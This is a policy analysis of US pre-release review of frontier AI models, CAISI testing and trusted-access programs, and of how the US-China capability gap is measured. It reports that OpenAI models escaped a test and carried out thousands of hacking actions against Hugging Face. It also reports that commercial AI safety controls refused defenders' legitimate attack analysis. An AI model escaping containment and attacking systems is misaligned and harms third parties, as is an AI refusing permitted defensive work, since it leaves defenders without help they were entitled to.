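Trump left the details to a framework that officials were to design with developers by August 1. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and the White House said it met the deadline but would not publish the framework (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Officials presented the framework to companies on August 4 without letting them scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that the companies had been relying largely on memory since then.

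Outsiders know only what people at those meetings have disclosed. Attendees told Axios, for another *Scoop* (2026), that a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither of which the framework defines. It isn't clear how this definition fits with the NSA's classified threshold, which concerns only hacking. Several officials will share the review, and no single agency will be in charge. The models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.

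The rule would also limit access by "employees" during the review. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a developer that takes part could lose up to a month of using its best model for research. But the rule may apply to government employees, since the order calls for protection against insiders when agencies have access.

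Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. Reviewers then see nearly the same product that customers will get, but the developer's staff may already have used it for months. The order's wording would allow earlier access, and the America First Policy Institute wants officials to insist on it.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows that a review ahead of launch can come too late. OpenAI models escaped from a test and carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a Hugging Face analysis cited in *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). At least one of the models was unreleased, so the harm came before any such review would have begun. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and that OpenAI confirmed five days later that the models were its own.

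A duty to report incidents would have helped more than early access. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but the American framework has no process for reporting them publicly.

The framework therefore gives agencies useful warning about models near release but little about earlier ones. It also helps less with their daily work than "early access" suggests, because an agency may need most of the 30 days to get a model running on its own networks. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order brought no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse meant to coordinate patches.

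### CAISI's tests

In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in letting CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, examine their models. The three renegotiated earlier voluntary agreements to fit Trump's AI Action Plan (Nextgov, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). Meta was not among the five. The agreements let CAISI test models in classified settings and test versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

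Officials need to test the normal version as well, because the right response to a dangerous ability depends on how strong the safeguards are.

The version with reduced safeguards is also the most dangerous one to test, as the AI Security Institute discovered when it left Mythos 5 connected to the internet. Testing on a classified network without outside connections removes most of that risk. It also lets testers use secrets, such as known weaknesses in American systems, without making them public.

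CAISI's tests give officials good warning and carry a low risk of misuse because few people take part. The tests can include unreleased models, but each developer decides which models to submit, and CAISI cannot stop a release.

CAISI's independence has weakened since May. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). Officials can still learn from the tests, but outsiders can no longer tell whether the White House is ignoring a bad result or exaggerating a mild one. This matters more while the administration is in court against one of the developers.

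### Stronger tools for vetted defenders

Safeguards that stop a model from helping with attacks can also obstruct people who are fighting one. When Hugging Face's security team investigated the July breach, it first tried commercial AI services, but the services' safety controls blocked the work because analyzing an attack means submitting the attacker's commands and code. The team then turned to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days.

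Under a trusted-access program, a developer vets an organization, gives it a stronger or less restricted model, and records how its staff use it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was an early version. Ondrejka wants verified and logged access for qualified defenders at federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors, with a way to add people quickly in an emergency. He proposes measuring success by how long an authorized defender waits for the best available tool. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges a commercial interest in the access rules.

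The Hugging Face case only partly supports him. The refusals delayed the defenders and pushed them toward a Chinese model, but that model was good enough for the investigation. A harder investigation might have needed abilities that no free model had.

Logging limits misuse less than it seems to. Ondrejka concedes that an intruder could steal a defender's credentials, and that an insider would want exactly this kind of model. OpenAI's escaped models averaged at least 3,500 hacking actions a day. If an intruder using a defender's account worked at that speed, a log read days later would have recorded the attack without stopping it. The developer therefore needs to monitor use as it happens and be able to cut off an account, though Trump's June memorandum discourages that ability to cut off access for systems agencies depend on.

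For covered models, officials now help decide who counts as trusted. About 100 organizations had access by early August, but nobody had published the criteria (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). A hospital or small security firm that gets turned down has no way to learn why. It is also unclear whether allied governments can qualify, a question Conner (2026) was still raising in October in *The Many Open Questions*.

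### Steps short of a shutdown

In June, officials who were worried about Fable 5's safeguards issued an order that led to two models going offline worldwide. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, published in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, blames the lack of a trusted process for checking such a concern and responding in proportion. He asks Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, proper funding and protection against capture by industry or politicians. He also wants a path toward recognizing allies' reviews, so that a developer might not have to repeat the process in every country.

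One worry is that companies or the White House would capture the agency. Rasser replies that the existing process is already open to capture, because officials acted in June on a weakness that Amazon's researchers had reportedly found in a competitor's product, and it is unclear whether anyone independent had confirmed it. He is right about the existing process, but that doesn't show a new agency would resist the same pressures. Its independence would depend largely on who appoints its head and whether the president can fire that person.

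De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, gives a more detailed list of what a review could decide. Officials could let a model proceed, let it proceed with conditions, limit who gets it, delay it for a fixed period to gather evidence, or restrict it under a named law. They would have to give written reasons, and the developer could appeal. If time ran out without a decision, the developer could release the model.

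Under these rules, officials might have let Americans keep using Fable 5 while Anthropic repaired its safeguards, and there would have been no reason for the NSA to lose access to Mythos 5. Officials could still have shut both models down if the danger was serious enough. With automatic release, a developer could use up the review period by cooperating slowly, so the period should start only when reviewers have a working model.

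A new law would also settle what power the government has. Rasser notes that lawyers dispute whether export controls cover a foreigner who uses a model on American servers, because the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer sued over the June order on similar grounds.

The table compares these arrangements. An agency would probably need more than one, because the ones that give the best warning don't supply a model for daily work.

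| Arrangement | Who can refuse | Warning to officials | Usable capability | Limits on misuse | Undisclosed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order and framework | The developer, on paper | Good for hacking ability, but late | Up to 30 days before partners | Secure storage and logs, reportedly | Possible, but officials prefer models near launch |
| CAISI agreements | The developer | Good, including with safeguards reduced | None | Few testers | Some, if the developer submits them |
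| Trusted access | The developer; also officials, for covered models | Little | Strong, for vetted defenders | Vetting and logs; live monitoring needed | Only if the developer offers them |
| Rasser's review agency (proposed) | The agency, within limits set by Congress | Potentially good | None directly | Conditions on release | Only if Congress includes them |

### When a voluntary scheme works like a license

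Critics from the left and right argue that the June order created a licensing system in all but name. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues this from the left. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic, and released it publicly only after officials gave what Axios described as a green light. Anthropic announced the same day as OpenAI that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

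*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get its license.

The administration can answer that no law makes a developer wait. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a permit system without a basis in statute, and the order claims no such basis. But a developer has to weigh the delay from cooperating against what could happen if it refused. OpenAI lost 13 days by cooperating. Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days, and a lawsuit could take much longer. De Mooy thinks the labs have probably weighed this and decided that resisting would be worse for them. No major developer is known to have launched a covered model against the government's wishes.

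For the few companies with models in this class, the critics are therefore largely right. A two-week delay would hardly affect the race with China, but the uncertainty could do more damage. An ordinary license comes with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, and these companies have to plan launches without any of them. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and judicial review. That would make the licensing more transparent but would not end it.

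### What secrecy costs

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the framework and its legal basis (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). Its list of the records shows that the framework is seven pages long and that another 28 records are messages to AI labs about which partners officials had cleared. The earliest message dates from June 25, so officials were already deciding who could have these models more than a month before the framework was finished.

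Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A public list of companies with the best hacking model would help thieves choose targets, and a published benchmark would help developers train their models to score below the threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that officials may need to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works", as Mitchell reports. De Mooy points to the export rules for encryption. The government published the key lengths that triggered a review, so companies knew when they needed one, but kept its assessment methods secret.

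Secrecy can also weaken the warning the framework is meant to provide. According to Semafor, companies that officials never briefed may decline to take part because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Officials briefed the best-known labs, so the model they miss is more likely to come from a smaller developer and turn out to be unexpectedly good at hacking.

It also prevents anyone from checking for favoritism. Conner imagines the White House approving the Republican National Committee for early access and refusing the Democratic National Committee. He has no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the records that would show it are withheld.

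### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework leaves out open-weight models, and people briefed on it told Axios that it expressly doesn't restrict them after release. Critics object that this leaves the main Chinese models unexamined, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all publish their weights. But Chinese labs would have no reason to volunteer their models to the NSA. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen."

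American officials can download and test these models after release, as CAISI has done with Chinese models. But they get no head start on hackers, who can download the same weights on the same day, and no American rule for developers could give them one.

The exemption matters more for American open-weight models. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and repair its safeguards, but nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, so a check before release is most valuable for the models the framework exempts. The risk is smaller as long as open models are less capable than the best closed ones, and a heavy review could push users toward Qwen. Ondrejka wants more American open models because classified networks can't call a commercial service over the internet. A voluntary test of hacking ability before release would not conflict with that aim.

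People in the industry disagree about whom the exemption helps. A former Biden adviser told Axios that it could help Chinese open-source companies, while some makers of open models told Nolan that customers may prefer closed products that appear to have the government's approval. Both are guesses about how buyers will behave, and the traffic in June suggests that buyers care a great deal about price.

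The administration has considered other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and a rule making American companies that host them liable for security breaches. These measures could reduce American dependence on Chinese models, but a hacker in another country could still run them. Officials told companies in August that they might later extend the framework to open models.

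## How the gap between American and Chinese models is measured

A month's delay in supplying an agency matters little if American labs are a year ahead of Chinese ones, but a lot if they are two months ahead. Estimates of the gap published in 2026 range from "around 3 percent" to nine months. The gap changed during the year, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people measured and how they converted it into time.

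### Scores on a common scale

A benchmark is a set of tasks with checkable answers. A single benchmark stops separating the best models once they all score near 100%, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI fits one statistical model to all the results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

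In data Epoch AI collected on September 1, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, at 162.5. The best Chinese model was Kimi K3, at 157.3, followed by Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 156.4 and the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 155.2. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes K3 as a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that can read images and take in a million tokens at once.

Moonshot released a successor, K3.1 Pro, in October, too late to be included in these figures (Deutscher 2026, *Moonshot AI launches new flagship Kim K3.1 Pro model with 3T parameters*). Surge AI, a company that sells training data, reports an early result for it in *DAYJOB*. On 60 hard software tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 16.7% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6%. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder each scored 16.1%, so Anthropic and OpenAI were the only American companies ahead of Moonshot on this test.

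The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a rival scale, the Intelligence Index, built from nine evaluations. Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives K3 a score of 57, comparable to the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were then seven and twelve weeks old. The company gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in November. But it sometimes changes the tests behind the index, so subtracting K3's July score from Fable 5.2's November score could be misleading.

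News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, which sells research to investors, found 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3%. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the scale used to calculate them. Kimi K3's ECI is 3% below Fable 5's, but if Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower, the gap would be 8%.

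### Turning points into months

The simplest way to convert a score gap into time is to divide it by the pace of progress. Since September 2024, the best score on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year. When Kimi K3 came out on July 16, it was 5.15 points behind Fable 5, or about 4.4 months at that pace.

The other method is to look up when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to reach K3's 157.3, with a score of 158.6. It came out on March 5, 133 days before K3, which is again a gap of 4.4 months. The table shows the results of both methods on Epoch AI's September data.

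| Chinese model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Best American ECI then | Months behind, by dividing | Months behind, by date of first American match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20 | 151.0 | 158.6 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24 | 149.2 | 161.7 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16 | 152.0 | 162.5 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2 | 156.4 | 162.5 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
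| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | August 13 | 155.2 | 162.5 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

The methods agree on K3 because the best American score happened to rise at close to its average pace between March and July. They disagree by two months on the first DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out one day after OpenAI raised the American record from 158.6 to 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro. If DeepSeek had released its model two days earlier, the division method would have given 8.0 months instead of 10.7, while the date method would still have given 8.5.

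The date method has a different weakness, because the American record rises in jumps. DeepSeek's August model scored 155.18, just above GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.07 in December 2025. If the DeepSeek model had scored 0.12 points lower, its American match would have moved from February back to December, and its lag would have grown from six months to eight. Epoch AI can't measure scores that precisely. Its 90% range for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would put K3 anywhere from just under three months to seven months behind.

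By November the two methods gave very different results. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, almost 17 points above K3. Division gives a lag of 14 months, but GPT-5.4 Pro, which had beaten K3's score, was only eight months old. Division overstates the lag because American progress had sped up to about 21 points a year since December. Even eight months is probably too long for China as a whole, since K3.1 Pro had come out by then.

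In a May analysis, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by 8 points, or four months, since January. Faster progress also helps explain why 8 points amounted to only four months. Gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months at 14 points a year, but took about four and a half at the pace of the preceding half-year.

Epoch AI also recalculates every score as new results come in. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while the November newsletter gave it 169. Subtracting K3's September score from a November score therefore gives only an approximate gap.

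The date method is the better guide to how long an American head start lasts, because it counts the time between actual releases. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Neither method predicts how long Chinese labs will take to match the newest American model.

### CAISI's evaluations

In a May 1 report, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Seven were public, and the other two were a restricted set of reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI-2 and CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI chose the benchmarks before seeing any results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

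CAISI gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when the two are equal. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and puts them on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving it.

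| Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
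| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, and the two models also match on the ECI. But V4 Pro may not have been China's best model at the time. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores higher on the ECI and was only five months behind. The eight-month gap may therefore be a better measure of DeepSeek's lag than of China's.

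The Decoder suspected CAISI of a political agenda because CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while the Intelligence Index shows it staying about the same. On the ECI, the best American model led the best Chinese model by 6.6 points at the start of December 2025, 10.7 in late April and 5.2 in mid-July, so a chart starting in December would show the gap widening if it ended in April but not if it ended in July.

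Politics may affect which results CAISI publishes, and when. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders failed to decide what to do.

CAISI's next report on a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 8, 2026), found a smaller gap. It rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 overall, which was six months older, and with Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking, which was four months older. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7, which had been out for two months, and Opus 4.8.

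### Gaps in a single skill

A model can nearly match the best models on a general index and still be far behind in the skill an agency wants. On a private test of office work, Artificial Analysis rated K3 at 1543 and Fable 5 at 1574. If these ratings work like chess ratings, Fable 5 would win only about 54% of direct comparisons.

K3 did much worse at hacking. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, a test in which a model is given a known flaw in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and builds the most powerful attack it can. The most severe attacks let the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models did so for an average of 20.

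The testers also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no defenders. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28, but K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the testers ran only a few tests and based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3's performance is so uneven.

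UK AISI's earlier analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on 70 short tasks but only a seven-month-old one on long attacks. UK AISI warned that these results did not mean open models would soon match the sudden improvement that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April. K3's results suggest that open models had still not matched it by July.

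A low hacking score may soon be harder to interpret. According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A low ExploitBench score for K3.1 Pro could reflect that decision, and Moonshot might still be able to supply the Chinese state with a more capable version.

### Leaked questions and test conditions

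A model may recall answers it could not have worked out if benchmark questions were in its training data, and developers can tune a model for well-known tests. Either could explain why, in CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 34 behind on PortBench, the secret one. But GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, shows the same pattern, so PortBench may just separate strong models from weaker ones better than the public test does.

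Other evidence suggests some tuning to benchmarks. Epoch AI says that developers of open-weight models seem to optimize for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates the Chinese lag. Companies also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list, and Fable 5 on 12.

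Small differences in how a tester runs a model also change its score. GLM-5.2's mathematics results fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI left out the instructions Z.ai recommends. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's test and 24% in the joint British and American report two weeks later. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

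For these hacking tests, the institutes used versions of American models with the outer safeguards switched off, which probably also overstates what American agencies have in practice. An agency that uses the ordinary version will meet refusals and get less out of the model than the institutes did.

### Cost per task

Most scores don't account for price, although a fixed budget buys far more work from a cheaper model. UK AISI calculated that one long hacking run, at list prices, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

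Repetition helps someone who needs to succeed only once. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But repetition doesn't help if the model lacks a necessary skill, and on a real network the failed attempts could alert the defenders.

The price advantage also shrinks as Chinese models improve. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), K3 cost $0.94 per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the office-work test, K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took almost an hour per task.

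### Open-weight and closed models

Some estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, but readers take them as comparisons of China with the United States. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports one such estimate by Mozilla. This kind of estimate leaves out any closed Chinese model that is better than the open ones. Alibaba, for example, offered Qwen3-Max only as a service. It also leaves out American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, though these have been weaker than the best Chinese ones.

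An agency can use an open-weight model more freely than a closed model with the same score. Even a closed model that scores a few points higher may be less useful than the open-weight one if the agency can reach it only over the internet.

### Computing power

Computing power is a better guide to which models a country can build next, and how many copies it can run, than to how good its current models are. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, some 120 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. Grok 4 scored only about two points higher. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, but even if it is several times too high, xAI used far more computing power than Moonshot.

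The national totals heavily favor the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15%. Private investment in AI was $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China, according to The Next Web. Chinese totals are hard to check, partly because of smuggling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

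If computing power matters as much as American labs believe, the gap should widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, argues that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Such forecasts call for caution because Moonshot built K3 while American export controls were already in force.

### Undisclosed models

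These measures cover only models that outsiders can test, but either country's best model may be available only to its developer's staff. The America First Policy Institute estimated that American labs' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, and the few known dates roughly fit that estimate. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released o3 almost four months after announcing it. A successor to Mythos reportedly finished training in late June, and by September 1 no public Anthropic model had beaten Fable 5 on the ECI. If the report is right, Anthropic probably held that model back for more than two months.

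These cases overrepresent long waits, because outsiders mostly hear about models that had one. Some waits are short. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported on July 17 that Anthropic was still building Claude Opus 5, and the company released it a week later. Two months is therefore a plausible estimate of the average, but it could easily be wrong by a month for any one company.

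Two months of progress adds 2.3 ECI points at the long-run pace and about 3.5 at the 2026 pace. A model does not have all of that gain on the day training ends, because developers keep improving it until release. The lead in a single skill can be much larger. CAISI tested Mythos Preview while it was unavailable to the public, and it scored 57% on ExploitBench. Opus 4.8, released seven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, scored 38%. Yet Mythos Preview did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on graduate-level science questions.

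Outsiders know far less about Chinese labs' internal models. Moonshot released K2.5, K2.6 and K3 at intervals of less than three months, and planned to publish K3's weights within 11 days of announcing it. A company that releases so often has little time to keep a finished model to itself, and one that wants foreign developers to adopt its models has a motive to publish quickly. Such a company could still have a stronger internal model. Moonshot limited K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, which hints that it may have had a version without the limit.

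This uncertainty matters because Chinese agencies might have access to internal models. Suppose that public American models are 4.4 months ahead of public Chinese ones, as they were when K3 came out, and that labs in both countries have internal models two months ahead of their public ones. The American lead would be 2.4 months if the NSA used only public models and its Chinese counterpart used internal ones, and 6.4 months if the reverse were true. Access alone accounts for this four-month difference, and two of those months depend on whether the Chinese agency has internal models, which nobody outside China has established.

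### Estimates and estimators

The dates below are those of publication, or of the data where a source gives only that.

| Estimate of the Chinese lag | Source | Date | Measure | Interest of the estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | ECI | Research group; OpenAI has funded one of its benchmarks |
| 2.7% | Stanford HAI, in The Next Web | April 2026 | Overall performance | University institute |
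| About 8 months | CAISI | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Part of the Commerce Department, which runs export controls |
| 4 months | Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, open-weight against closed | As above |
| 6% | Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | July 2026 (June data) | Overall performance | Sells research to investors |
| 6 months overall, 4 in hacking | CAISI | July 2026 | Benchmarks, GLM-5.2 | As above |
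| 4 to 7 months | UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, open-weight against closed | British government body concerned with AI risks |
| 4.4 months | Calculated from Epoch AI scores | Data to September 1, 2026 | ECI, Kimi K3, both methods | As above |
| 4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Undated | Open-weight against closed | Promotes open-source software |
| About 3% | China Daily | October 2026 | Overall performance | Chinese state newspaper |
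| Up to 9 months | Ahmed | November 2026 | Forecast | Technology news site |

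## How claims of a gap are made and tested in policy debates

Policymakers usually hear about the AI gap with China in a single sentence, such as "China is six months behind", from someone who wants a policy, rather than in a table of scores. The standard cautionary example is the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief between 1957 and 1961 that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles.

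### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The agencies later lowered their forecast, but it was still far too high. The table compares their February 1960 estimate with the true numbers from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history.

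| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' forecast of deployed Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was too high by a factor of 35 to 50. They had good evidence about Soviet missile tests and almost none about deployment, so they assumed the Soviets would mass-produce the missile they kept testing. But that missile was huge, and its fuel couldn't stay in the tank for long. The Soviets had decided to build only a few while they developed a better one. A CIA analyst calculated that a large program would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find any sign of them. The agencies knew that spy planes had missed much of the country, and they kept the forecast high.

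Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that wrote the American estimates of Soviet ICBMs, drafted a note in February 1961 saying that the agencies would have preferred to give no deployment numbers, but the weapon was too important for them to refuse. British analysts made better forecasts from much the same raw intelligence, so American assumptions were partly to blame for the errors.

Several people gained from the high missile forecasts. Air Force generals used them to attack President Eisenhower's defense policy, with support from senators including John F. Kennedy, who was about to run for president. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gained the prestige of a missile force he didn't have. But the Army and Navy also had interests at stake. Parkinson and Potter think the dissents in the August 1960 estimate served each service's short-term interests, yet the Army and Navy's forecast, the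 lowest in that estimate, was the closest to the truth. A motive is therefore a good reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

American satellites began returning usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. By the following summer, the photographs were good enough to identify ICBM sites, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had called the gap a hoax. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still slightly too high.

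By then Kennedy had narrowly won the 1960 election. In early 1961 he had sped up the Polaris missile submarine program and moved to double production capacity for Minuteman ICBMs. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Kennedy had reasons for building them besides the missile gap, such as replacing missiles that were easier to destroy on the ground. But RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the missile gap set patterns in the arms race that lasted throughout the Cold War.

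The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Satellites could settle the missile question because launchers are large and stay in one place. AI is harder to count, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, and photographs can't show how capable a model is. But anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model, whereas Kent's analysts could not test a Soviet missile. Americans in 1960 feared that they were behind, while most people in the AI debate think the United States is ahead and disagree about how far. Most importantly, a premature claim of an AI gap can come true within months, whereas the claim of a missile gap was simply false.

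### "A Chinese model has matched Mythos"

In mid-June 2026, while Anthropic's newest models were offline, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, found that it performed as well as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that researchers considered it equal to Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios but behind in other areas, limits that the headline of *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) left out.

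The claim suited people with different aims. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, presented GLM-5.2 as something export controls were designed to prevent. Critics of the June restrictions could cite it as proof that Washington was denying defenders tools that attackers could download. In the same month, the Chinese security company 360 announced tools that it said matched Mythos, and called the American model a strategic capability that China could not do without (AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). 360 sells security products, and Ofonagoro (2026), in *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos*, noted that it was unclear whether outsiders could verify the claim.

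The June tests mostly measured how well a model finds flaws. An attacker must also write code to exploit a flaw, and Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview had made a major advance in this skill. In CAISI's July tests of exploit writing, GLM-5.2's score was well under half of Mythos Preview's. The broad version of the claim was therefore false when people made it.

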